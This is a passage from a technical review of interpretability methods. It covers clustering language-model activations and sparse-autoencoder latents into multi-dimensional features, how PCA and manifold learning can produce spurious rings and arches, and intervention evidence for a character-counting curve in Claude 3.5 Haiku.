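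Soltanolkotabi and Candès (2011), in *A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers*, proved that a weaker condition is enough. For each subspace, $r$ is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the convex hull of the subspace's points and their mirror images, leaving out the point to be coded. The quantity $\mu$ measures how closely points from other subspaces line up with certain directions determined by the subspace's own points. No link crosses between subspaces if $\mu<r$ for every subspace and every omitted point.

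The radius is small when the points lie close to one line. Suppose a plane contains $(1,\,0.1,\,0)$, $(1,\,-0.1,\,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. Writing the last point in terms of the first two takes weights of 5 and −5, an absolute total of 10. If another subspace contains $(0,\,0.71,\,0.71)$ and $(0,\,0.71,\,-0.71)$, those two points can produce it with a total of only 1.41. The method minimizes this total, so it links the point to the wrong subspace.

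If the points are well spread, the subspaces may even intersect. For $N$ random points in random $d$-dimensional subspaces of an $n$-dimensional space, with about $\rho$ points per dimension in each subspace, links stay within subspaces with high probability as long as

$$d<\frac{c^2\log\rho}{12\log N}\,n,$$

where $c^2$ can be 1/8 once $\rho$ is large enough. With 100 million points, 32,000 subspaces and the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, the formula allows about 12 dimensions per subspace. The number of subspaces is therefore not the main obstacle for language models.

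The assumption that each point lies in only one of the subspaces does fail. Bhalla and colleagues point out that when an activation contains several concepts, its code has to draw on points from all of their subspaces. In the toy data, only the French recipe, one of seven texts, mixed concepts in this way, but in a language model nearly every activation does.

### One subspace, several clusters

Correct links are not enough, because the points of one subspace may still fall into separate pieces. Nasihatkon and Hartley (2011), in *Graph Connectivity In Sparse Subspace Clustering*, proved that this can't happen in two or three dimensions if the points are in general position. In four dimensions they found a counterexample, with points near two rings:

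$$(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \pm\delta,\ \pm\delta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(\pm\delta,\ \pm\delta,\ \cos\theta,\ \sin\theta).$$

Let the angles increase in steps of 20 degrees and let $\delta=0.3$. The code for $(1,0,\delta,\delta)$ with the smallest total weight, 1.06, uses the point's two neighbours along the ring and the two points that differ from it in the sign of one $\delta$. Any code that uses the other ring has a larger total weight. Every point therefore links only to its own ring, and one subspace becomes two clusters. Small shifts of the points don't change this, so the problem is not limited to perfectly regular data.

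In theory, this result protects the plane of the weekdays and the three-dimensional helix of the years from being split, but the links must also be strong enough to survive spectral clustering. *Unbiased Sparse Subspace Clustering By Selective Pursuit* (2016) shows that gaps in the data can produce spurious clusters even in a plane. Weekdays have such gaps because the activations for each day clump together. Suppose a Monday activation at the edge of its clump has another Monday 1 degree away on one side, and its nearest neighbor on the other side is an activation for a different day, 24 degrees away. Its code gives the near point a weight of 0.96 and the far one 0.04. Spectral clustering can easily cut links that weak, which would split the ring into seven concepts.

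One repair is to fit a subspace to each cluster and merge clusters whose subspaces nearly coincide. This works for the two rings because the points near each ring span all four dimensions. *Graph Connectivity in Noisy Sparse Subspace Clustering* (2015) proves that a method with such a merging step finds the right clusters even with noise, under conditions on how the points are spread. Elhamifar and Vidal warn that merging is sensitive to each cluster's assumed dimension and to the merging threshold. Merging would probably fail on the weekdays, since each day's clump spans little more than a line and these lines point in different directions.

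### Denser links and what they risk

Other remedies add links before the clustering step. *Scalable and Robust Sparse Subspace Clustering Using Randomized Clustering and Multilayer Graphs* (2018) tested the counterexample with 320 points in two subspaces, and the standard method returned four pieces. When every point had to use the same 50 anchor points, the graph had two pieces and all assignments were correct.

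Elhamifar and Vidal encourage shared anchors with a penalty on the number of different points that appear in any code. If this penalty is too strong, it joins subspaces that should stay separate. In their example, three lines cross in a plane, with one line at an angle $\theta$ to each of the other two. When $\theta$ is below about 72 degrees, the penalty alone is lower for a solution that links all three lines than for one that keeps them separate. They therefore recommend giving the penalty only a small weight.

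Low-rank representation, which Liu, Lin and Yu published in 2010, replaces the L1 norm with the nuclear norm:

$$\min_C\ \|C\|_*\quad\text{subject to}\quad X=XC .$$

If there is no noise and the points span the whole space, the solution is $C=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}X$. On the six single-topic texts, it links every French text to every other French text and to no cooking text, so gaps matter less. Adding the recipe changes all the links. The text at $(3,0)$ now has a weight of 0.35 on $(2,0)$ and −0.12 on $(0,3)$, and every French text is linked to every cooking text. In sparse subspace clustering, adding the recipe creates only two links, both involving the recipe itself.

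Low-rank representation is guaranteed to keep links within subspaces only if the subspaces are independent, which they cannot be under superposition. Its error rate on the videos was 5.4%, compared with 2.2% for sparse subspace clustering, though an extra processing step reduced it to 2.6%.

The elastic net, which Chong You and colleagues applied to subspace clustering in 2016, is a compromise that adds the squared weights to the L1 penalty. Squaring penalizes one large weight more than several small ones with the same total, so each point links to more neighbours. Increasing the squared term's share of the penalty connects points within a subspace better, but also creates more links between subspaces. With only the squared term, the method again links French texts to cooking texts. None of these denser variants appears to have been tested on transformer activations in published work.

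### Joining local models

Manifold learning has a different way to assemble fragments. A mixture of factor analyzers gives each region its own coordinates, but two neighbouring regions on the same curve may measure position in opposite directions and from different starting points. Alignment looks for maps $G_k$ from each region's coordinates $z_{ik}$ to shared ones, such that regions agree about the points they have in common:

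$$\min_{G_1,\dots,G_K}\ \sum_i\sum_{j,k}R_j(x_i)\,R_k(x_i)\,\big\|G_j(z_{ij})-G_k(z_{ik})\big\|_2^2 ,$$

with a condition on the scale, because otherwise all the maps could send everything to zero. Suppose two points have coordinates 1 and 2 in one region, and 0.5 and −0.5 in the next. Keeping the coordinate of the first region and replacing the coordinate $z$ of its neighbour with $1.5-z$ makes the regions agree.

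In 2002, Roweis, Saul and Hinton proposed fitting the mixture and the shared coordinates together by penalising disagreement between regions during training. Brand's charting, published a year later, fits the regions first and then solves for the maps directly, which avoids poor local optima in the alignment step.

Both methods depend on points with substantial responsibilities in two regions, and a language model's activations may include few of these. In 4,096 dimensions, an average log-density difference of only 0.01 per coordinate makes one region $e^{41}$ times as likely as another, so nearly all responsibilities would be close to zero or one.

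The points that regions do share can also be misleading. In the toy mixture, the French recipe belongs half to each region and has a local coordinate of zero in both. Alignment would therefore put the centres of the two regions in the same place, treating a text at $(2,0)$ and one at $(0,2)$ as the same. Shafran and colleagues found that neighbouring regions of their mixtures often share a theme, so there are fragments to join, but nobody appears to have tried aligning them.

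### From activations to latents

Clustering activations directly also takes far more memory and computation than clustering SAE atoms. The 100 million activations used for Shafran and colleagues' mixtures would need a table of $10^{16}$ link strengths, or 40 petabytes at four bytes each. The atoms of an SAE with 32,768 latents need about $10^9$, or 4 gigabytes. Storing only the non-zero links would greatly shrink the larger table, and anchor points would reduce the computation, so these demands alone might not rule out direct clustering. Neither change helps with activations that belong to several subspaces at once.

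The method can work on a neural network when each input has a single label. Saini, Devineni and Papalexakis (2021), in *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied it to image classifiers trained on single-label pictures. In deeper layers, the method increasingly linked pictures to others of the same class. No comparable result appears to exist for language models.

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that researchers should cluster atoms instead of activations. An activation may contain a weekday, a topic and a grammatical role, but an atom for Mondays could plausibly belong only to the weekday cluster.

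### Clustering atoms by direction

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) group atoms by cosine similarity. In the simplest version, they link each pair of atoms whose similarity reaches a threshold and treat each connected component as a group. They then switch off the latents outside the group and look at the shape of what the SAE still reconstructs.

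They argue that this should find features with two or more dimensions, because the sparsity penalty favours covering such a feature with many atoms, and neighbouring atoms will be similar.

On one layer of GPT-2, they used about 25,000 latents and replaced the threshold with spectral clustering. The reconstructions of some groups formed circles of weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. These groups also scored near the top on two automatic tests. One checks whether a rotation can split the shape into independent features. The other checks whether the shape is often close to zero along some direction, which suggests separate features that don't occur together. Further experiments showed that Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to calculate with weekdays and months.

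Engels and colleagues had difficulty running spectral clustering on all 65,536 atoms of a Mistral-7B SAE at once, so they used a threshold and got about 2,700 groups of between 2 and 1,000 atoms. Weekdays and months again formed circles, but no other group was obviously a multi-dimensional feature. A low threshold put all atoms in one group, and a high one left each atom on its own. The weekday group appeared only at thresholds in between, though over a fairly wide range.

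Single-linkage clustering is known to behave the same way. It joins two groups as soon as a member of one is close enough to a member of the other, so a chain of intermediate points can connect unrelated groups.

Clustering by similarity can also miss atoms that belong together. With 24 atoms evenly spaced around a ring, each has a similarity of 0.97 to its neighbours, so the ring is easy to find. But if the SAE uses only the three atoms it needs, any two of them have a similarity of −0.5, lower than two random directions would normally have. If a few atoms form a basis for a concept, they may all be perpendicular. Clustering by similarity therefore works best on concepts that the SAE splits into many similar atoms, and worst on those it represents with only a few.

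### Clustering atoms by subspace

K-subspace clustering avoids part of this problem. It works like K-means but fits a flat subspace to each group instead of a centre, so three atoms in one plane can share a group even if they point away from each other. But it can't recognise a group whose atoms are only a basis for their subspace. Any two atoms lie in a common plane, for example, so a plane that contains only two is no evidence that they belong together.

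In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) applied this method to the 16,384 atoms of a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, dividing them into 512 groups in one run and 768 in another. Levinson was looking for groups whose activity forms a triangle or a higher-dimensional counterpart, with a distinct situation at each corner and mixtures in between. In one group, the corners seemed to correspond to the first, second and third person.

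Thirteen groups, with 4 to 26 latents each, had a suitable shape. Such a shape can also arise when latents only cover different parts of a space, so Levinson tested whether a token's position in the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent did. Five groups passed this test near the corners or in the interior, and two of those five passed in both regions.

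As a control, Levinson divided the latents at random into groups of the same sizes. Only three random groups had a suitable shape, and according to the reported scores none passed the predictive test. This comparison is too small to settle much, because if five of the 16 suitable groups had passed for reasons unrelated to the clustering, all five would have been among the 13 clustered groups about 29% of the time. Clustering produced 13 groups with a suitable shape and random division produced three, which is better evidence that the clustering finds some structure. The pipeline also recovered all five components in a small transformer trained on data with a known structure.

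### Clustering latents by when they activate

Bhalla and colleagues ignore the atoms' directions and ask which latents are active together. Let $s_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if not. They fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The terms $h_i$ account for how often each latent is active, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct relation between two latents after accounting for all the others. Simple correlations mix direct and indirect relations. Suppose the coupling is 1 between latents A and B and between B and C, but 0 between A and C, and all the $h_i$ are zero. The correlation is 0.76 for A and B, and 0.58 for A and C because both are related to B.

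The sign of the couplings between a concept's latents depends on how the SAE represents the concept. Under capture, the latents are active together, so their couplings are positive. Under shattering, when one latent is active the others are less likely to be, so their couplings are negative. The procedure therefore groups latents into communities by the size of their couplings, ignoring sign. It then checks whether each community's activity is low-dimensional, as it should be for a single manifold.

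On a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents for Llama-3.1-8B, this method recovered communities for temperature, colours and political bias, which the researchers already knew from labelled examples. It also found a new one for uncertainty and measurement error in scientific texts.

They compared five ways to measure how related two latents are, using the three most important latents each for colours, weekdays and temperature:

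- cosine similarity of the atoms
- conditional co-activation, or how often one latent is active when the other is
- correlation of the latents' strengths
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often both are active with what chance would predict
- Ising couplings.

The Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the three concepts most clearly, while cosine similarity and correlation failed. This shows that atom similarity can fail, but nine latents give only 36 pairs, too few for a good estimate of how often it does. Conditional co-activation takes much less computation than the Ising model because it only requires counting, and the comparison gives no strong reason to prefer the Ising model.

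The Ising model needs a lot of data for rare latents, which makes negative couplings between rare tiles hard to establish. Suppose latents for Monday and Tuesday are each active on one token in 10,000. If they were unrelated, they would be active together on about five of the 500 million tokens used to train the SAE. There would be a 0.7% chance of never seeing them together, so their never appearing together is weak evidence of a negative coupling when there are more than 500 million pairs of latents to check.

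Interpreting the couplings also requires assuming that every pattern of active and inactive latents has nonzero probability. Otherwise, two latents with a coupling of zero may still be related given the others. TopK SAEs violate this assumption by capping the number of active latents per token. BatchTopK SAEs come closer to satisfying it because they fix only the average number.

| Source | Basis for grouping | Model | Latents | Groups found |
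|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | similar atoms | GPT-2 | about 25,000 | weekdays, months, years |
| Engels and colleagues | similar atoms | Mistral-7B | 65,536 | weekdays, months |
| Levinson | atoms in one subspace | Gemma-2-9B | 16,384 | 13 candidates, 5 of which predict better than single latents |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Ising couplings | Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 | temperature, colours, political bias, scientific uncertainty |

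### Why grouping remains a workaround

A good group is useful even if its latents are individually hard to interpret. Bhalla and colleagues found each activation's position in the subspace spanned by a group's three atoms by projecting the activation onto it. These positions showed the ring of weekdays and the arrangement of colours more faithfully than the latents' strengths did.

They nevertheless call grouping after training "a workaround, not a solution". The communities are clearest when the couplings within a group are all positive or all negative. But their SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B mostly diluted concepts over many overlapping latents, which mixes positive and negative couplings and makes the communities less distinct.

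Latents that respond to more than one concept make the groups even less distinct. A latent for "blue square" belongs with both the colours and the shapes, but all the clustering methods in the table assign it to a single group. These methods still assume that each item has one label, though this is more plausible for latents than for activations. If the SAE has merged two concepts into one latent, no later grouping can separate them.

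## Shapes that come from the method, not the model

Researchers usually infer that a concept is curved by plotting the activations for each weekday or year along two or three principal components and seeing a ring or an arch. Similar plots have been used in manifold learning for decades, and in several well-studied cases part of the shape came from the method used to make the plot.

### One false link

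Isomap measures distances along a network that links each point to its neighbours. This goes wrong if the network links two points that are close in space but far apart along the manifold. Suppose 100 points lie one unit apart along an open curve whose ends nearly touch. If noise causes a single link of length 1 between the ends, Isomap returns a ring instead of a line, because 1,225 of the 4,950 pairwise distances shrink and the longest drops from 99 to 50.

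Balasubramanian and Schwartz (2002), in *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability*, demonstrated the problem on the Swiss roll, a rolled-up sheet of 1,000 points that Isomap's inventors had used to show that the method works. They added a little noise and still linked all points within 5 units of each other, a radius that had worked without noise. Isomap then produced a sheet with large folds. They argued that choosing a safe radius requires already knowing the shape.

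Isomap's inventors replied that a radius between 4.3 and 4.6 handled the same noise well. One can find such a radius by trying several and looking for a range in which nearly all points stay connected and a flat map still reproduces the network distances. This worked for noise of up to about 12% of the gap between the roll's layers with 1,000 points, and up to 20% with 2,000 points.

*Contagion Dynamics for Manifold Learning* (2020) points out that no radius works for some sparse and noisy data sets. CycleCut, a method by Gashler and Martinez (2012), removes all false links under certain conditions, but it also cuts genuine loops, so it would break a real ring of weekdays.

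Most of the rings and curves in language models were found with PCA. False links between neighbouring points can't explain these shapes because PCA doesn't use such links, though PCA can mislead in another way.

### How an ordering becomes an arch

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, compared the 2005 votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives. They treated how often each pair disagreed as a distance, compressed the larger distances, and applied multidimensional scaling, which looks for coordinates that reproduce a table of distances. This produced two arches, one for each party. A member's place along the arch broadly matched independent ratings of how liberal they were, so a single left–right scale had turned into a curve in two dimensions. Archaeologists, ecologists and psychologists had seen the same arch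 in their own data.

The arch follows from one assumption, that similarity depends only on distance along the scale. Let $t_i$ be the position of point $i$, and let $C(t_i-t_j)$ be the dot product of points $i$ and $j$, with $C(u)=C(-u)$. The coordinates that PCA returns are the eigenvectors of this table of dot products, after centring, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. For evenly spaced points on a ring, a cosine with a whole number of waves is an eigenvector:

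$$\sum_j C(t_j-t_i)\cos(\omega t_j)=\sum_u C(u)\cos(\omega t_i+\omega u)=\cos(\omega t_i)\sum_u C(u)\cos(\omega u).$$

The sine terms cancel because $C$ is symmetric. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs. If similarity fades gradually with distance, the lowest-frequency pair has the largest eigenvalue, and plotting its cosine against its sine gives a circle.

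For example, suppose each day of the week has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.6 with the days next to it, 0.2 with those two days away and 0 with the rest. The three pairs of waves then have eigenvalues of 1.66, 0.37 and 0.17, so a perfect ring accounts for 75% of the variance.

On an open line the ends disturb the cancellation, but the leading components remain close to half a wave and a full wave. If $t$ runs from 0 to 1, these are roughly $\cos(\pi t)$ and $\cos(2\pi t)$. Because

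$$\cos(2\pi t)=2\cos^2(\pi t)-1,$$

plotting one against the other gives a parabola. The two ends of the scale land at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$ and the middle at $(0,-1)$. For a similarity of $e^{-|s-t|}$, Diaconis and colleagues derived waves close to $\sin(3.67(t-\tfrac12))$ and $\cos(6.39(t-\tfrac12))$. The sine passes its peak just before the end of the scale, so the tips of the arch curl inwards like a horseshoe.

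PCA only rotates the data and drops some axes, so it can't bend a straight line. If activations form an arch under PCA, they lie on a curved path. The second axis is not a second variable, because both axes are functions of position along that path. Multidimensional scaling is less reliable, because compressing the large distances beforehand can bend a straight line.

### Waves in data without waves

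Even a path that wanders at random produces these curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a walk in which every step goes in a new random direction. With many steps and even more dimensions, the $k$-th principal component is a cosine with $k$ half-waves, and its share of the variance is

$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

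In PCA of a high-dimensional random walk, the first component explains 61% of the variance and the second explains 15%. In a test with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the plots closely matched the predicted curves. If a model's activation for each year were the previous year's plus a random change, the years would therefore form a smooth arch, with ripples in the third and later components.

Shinn described a related problem in neuroscience in 2023. As Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, explain in a commentary on that work, PCA finds oscillations in signals that are merely smooth, or that are shifted copies of one another. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a short derivation. Suppose every neuron $i$ responds with the same bump $z(t)$, at its own strength $a_i$ and with a small time shift $\tau_i$. Then

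$$y_i(t)=a_i\,z(t+\tau_i)\approx a_i\,z(t)+a_i\tau_i\,z'(t).$$

PCA returns the bump and its slope $z'(t)$, which rises and then dips below zero. Later terms of the expansion add more swings, so one bump looks like several waves. The same could happen with age in a language model if different coordinates of the activation responded to slightly different ages.

### Where the symmetry comes from

Language models aren't trained to place months on a ring, so something in the text must make their similarity depend on distance. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to how often words occur near each other. They start from word embeddings, simpler models that give each word one fixed vector. Such a model approximately learns the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

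$$M_{ij}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ close together and $P_i$ is the overall frequency of word $i$. In Wikipedia, the entry for two months depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, and the entry for two years on the number of years between them. The derivation above then gives a ring for the months and an open, rippled curve for the years.

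For a similarity that falls off as $e^{-|\Delta t|/\sigma}$, the wave with frequency $k_n$ has an amplitude proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}},$$

so slow waves dominate. The equations for the years are the horseshoe equations in different units. On a scale from −1 to 1 with $\sigma=2$, they give the same two waves that Diaconis and colleagues found. The predicted shapes closely match both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models.

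The theory also explains why a linear probe can read a year or a latitude from an activation. A sum of the first few waves can approximate a straight ramp, so a probe succeeds even though the years lie on a curve. The probe's success is therefore weak evidence that the model stores the years along a straight line.

The months form a ring even without data on how often they occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues removed all month–month entries from the matrix for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, and the months still formed a ring, in the right order, in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. They left out May because it is also a verb. Other words also vary with the season. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August". A handful of such words was enough to recover the order, while number words were not. The leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words,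 so deleting the 144 entries for twelve months hardly affects them.

The ring is therefore a real property of the representation, because it is already present in the distances between activations before PCA displays it. However, any method that represents these statistics well would produce the ring, whether or not the model computes anything with it. The theory also covers only part of what a transformer does. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer, which fixed word statistics can't explain.

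### Tests for a plotted shape

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels. Seven points around a circle have 360 possible orders, ignoring rotation and reflection, so random points would show the weekdays in the right order about once in 360 plots. The right order is therefore convincing in a single plot, but less convincing if someone has looked at several pairs of components in each of 32 layers. Twelve months have about 20 million possible orders, so they are much less likely to appear in the right order by chance, even across that many plots.

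Comparison with shuffled data can only show that the points have some order, which a random walk also has. For an open curve such as the years, a stricter control is a random walk with the same number of points and similar step lengths. A ring such as the months is easier to distinguish from a random walk, because December lies next to January, while the two ends of a random walk are usually far apart.

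Testing on new prompts shows whether the shape depends on one template, but that is not enough if someone used the day labels to search for the ring. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear map can normally place the average activations for the seven days anywhere in a plane, including on a circle in the wrong order. New Monday prompts would then land on the spot chosen for Monday, and the false ring would pass the test. A better test is to fit the map on six days and check whether the seventh lands in its correct place on the circle.

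Another question is whether there are enough points to establish a shape at all. Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger gave a sufficient condition in 2008. It depends on the manifold's reach $\tau$, the largest distance within which every point in space has a single nearest point on the manifold. A tight bend or two nearby layers make it small, and both also cause false links in Isomap. If every point on the manifold is within $\varepsilon/2$ of a sample and

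$$\varepsilon<\sqrt{3/5}\;\tau,$$

then balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around the samples join into a shape with the same holes as the manifold.

A ring of radius 1 has a reach of 1, so every point on it must be within about 0.39 of a sample, which takes at least nine evenly spaced samples. Twelve months are enough. The seven weekdays may still form a ring, but their averages are too few to guarantee it, even without noise. The condition also applies only if there is a manifold between the samples. Researchers can check this for ages or temperatures by using intermediate values, but it is less clear what lies between Monday and Tuesday.

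### Steering from one value to the next

None of these tests shows that the model uses the shape, because that requires intervening on the activations. In layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly along the way, as they also did in tasks such as naming a colour from its numerical code and describing a temperature in words.

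This is good evidence that these parts of the activation affect the output, but weaker evidence that the curve matters, because neighbouring values are so close together. On a ring of radius 1, the straight line from Wednesday to Thursday is at most 0.1 from the arc, so a model's output could change just as smoothly even if the model didn't use the curvature.

A longer move, such as from Monday to Thursday, would distinguish the two explanations. Halfway there, a path along the ring lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, while a straight line is only 0.22 radii from the centre. If the model uses the ring, it should answer "Tuesday" and then "Wednesday" along the ring, but give no clear answer along the straight line. The paper's main text does not report this comparison.

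### Counting characters to break a line

The strongest evidence that a model computes with a curve comes from a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, gave it text wrapped at a fixed width of between 15 and 150 characters. To predict the next line break, the model must track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives only tokens.

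They averaged the activations after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95% of their variance. That figure alone means little, because a long random walk would have about 91% of its variance in six components. A linear probe predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, although the averages don't lie on a line. Ten latents from a dictionary of 10 million cover the curve, each active on a stretch of it.

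The interventions are more informative. Gurnee and colleagues compared removing the count subspace with removing random subspaces of the same size. Removing the count subspace had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. They also changed the apparent count in a prompt where the next word, "aluminum", would not fit on the line, by subtracting the average activation for the true count of 42 and adding the average for another count. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

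They also found attention heads that use the curve. An attention head compares two tokens by multiplying their activations by learned matrices and taking a dot product. Before the multiplication, the directions for the current character count and the line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After it, in one of these heads, the similarity reaches almost 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. The head therefore responds when the line is nearly full. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost none of this pattern. Several heads, with different offsets between count and width, together estimate how many characters remain.

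Storing the count and the width on curves lets a head rotate one set of positions until it lines up with the other. If the model stored them as lengths along single directions, the dot product would only multiply the two numbers, so it would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

Ripples can appear in the plot even if the model tracks nothing that repeats every few characters. Gurnee and colleagues started with points on a circle in 150 dimensions, each similar only to its neighbours, and projected them onto the five leading components. The projected points had ripples like those in Haiku. The researchers also got ripples by simulating 100 points in six dimensions, each attracting its neighbours and repelling all the others.

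The curve also may not have the tidy shape its plot suggests. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an ideal helix to a model's character counts. The fit was fair for counts from 20 to 150 ($R^2$ = 0.69), but $R^2$ dropped to 0.18 when the range extended to 300. Removing the helix's directions at one layer had little effect on line breaks within the shorter range, though errors increased for wider lines. Gurnee and colleagues' substitutions avoid this problem because they used measured averages, which are valid whatever the curve's shape.
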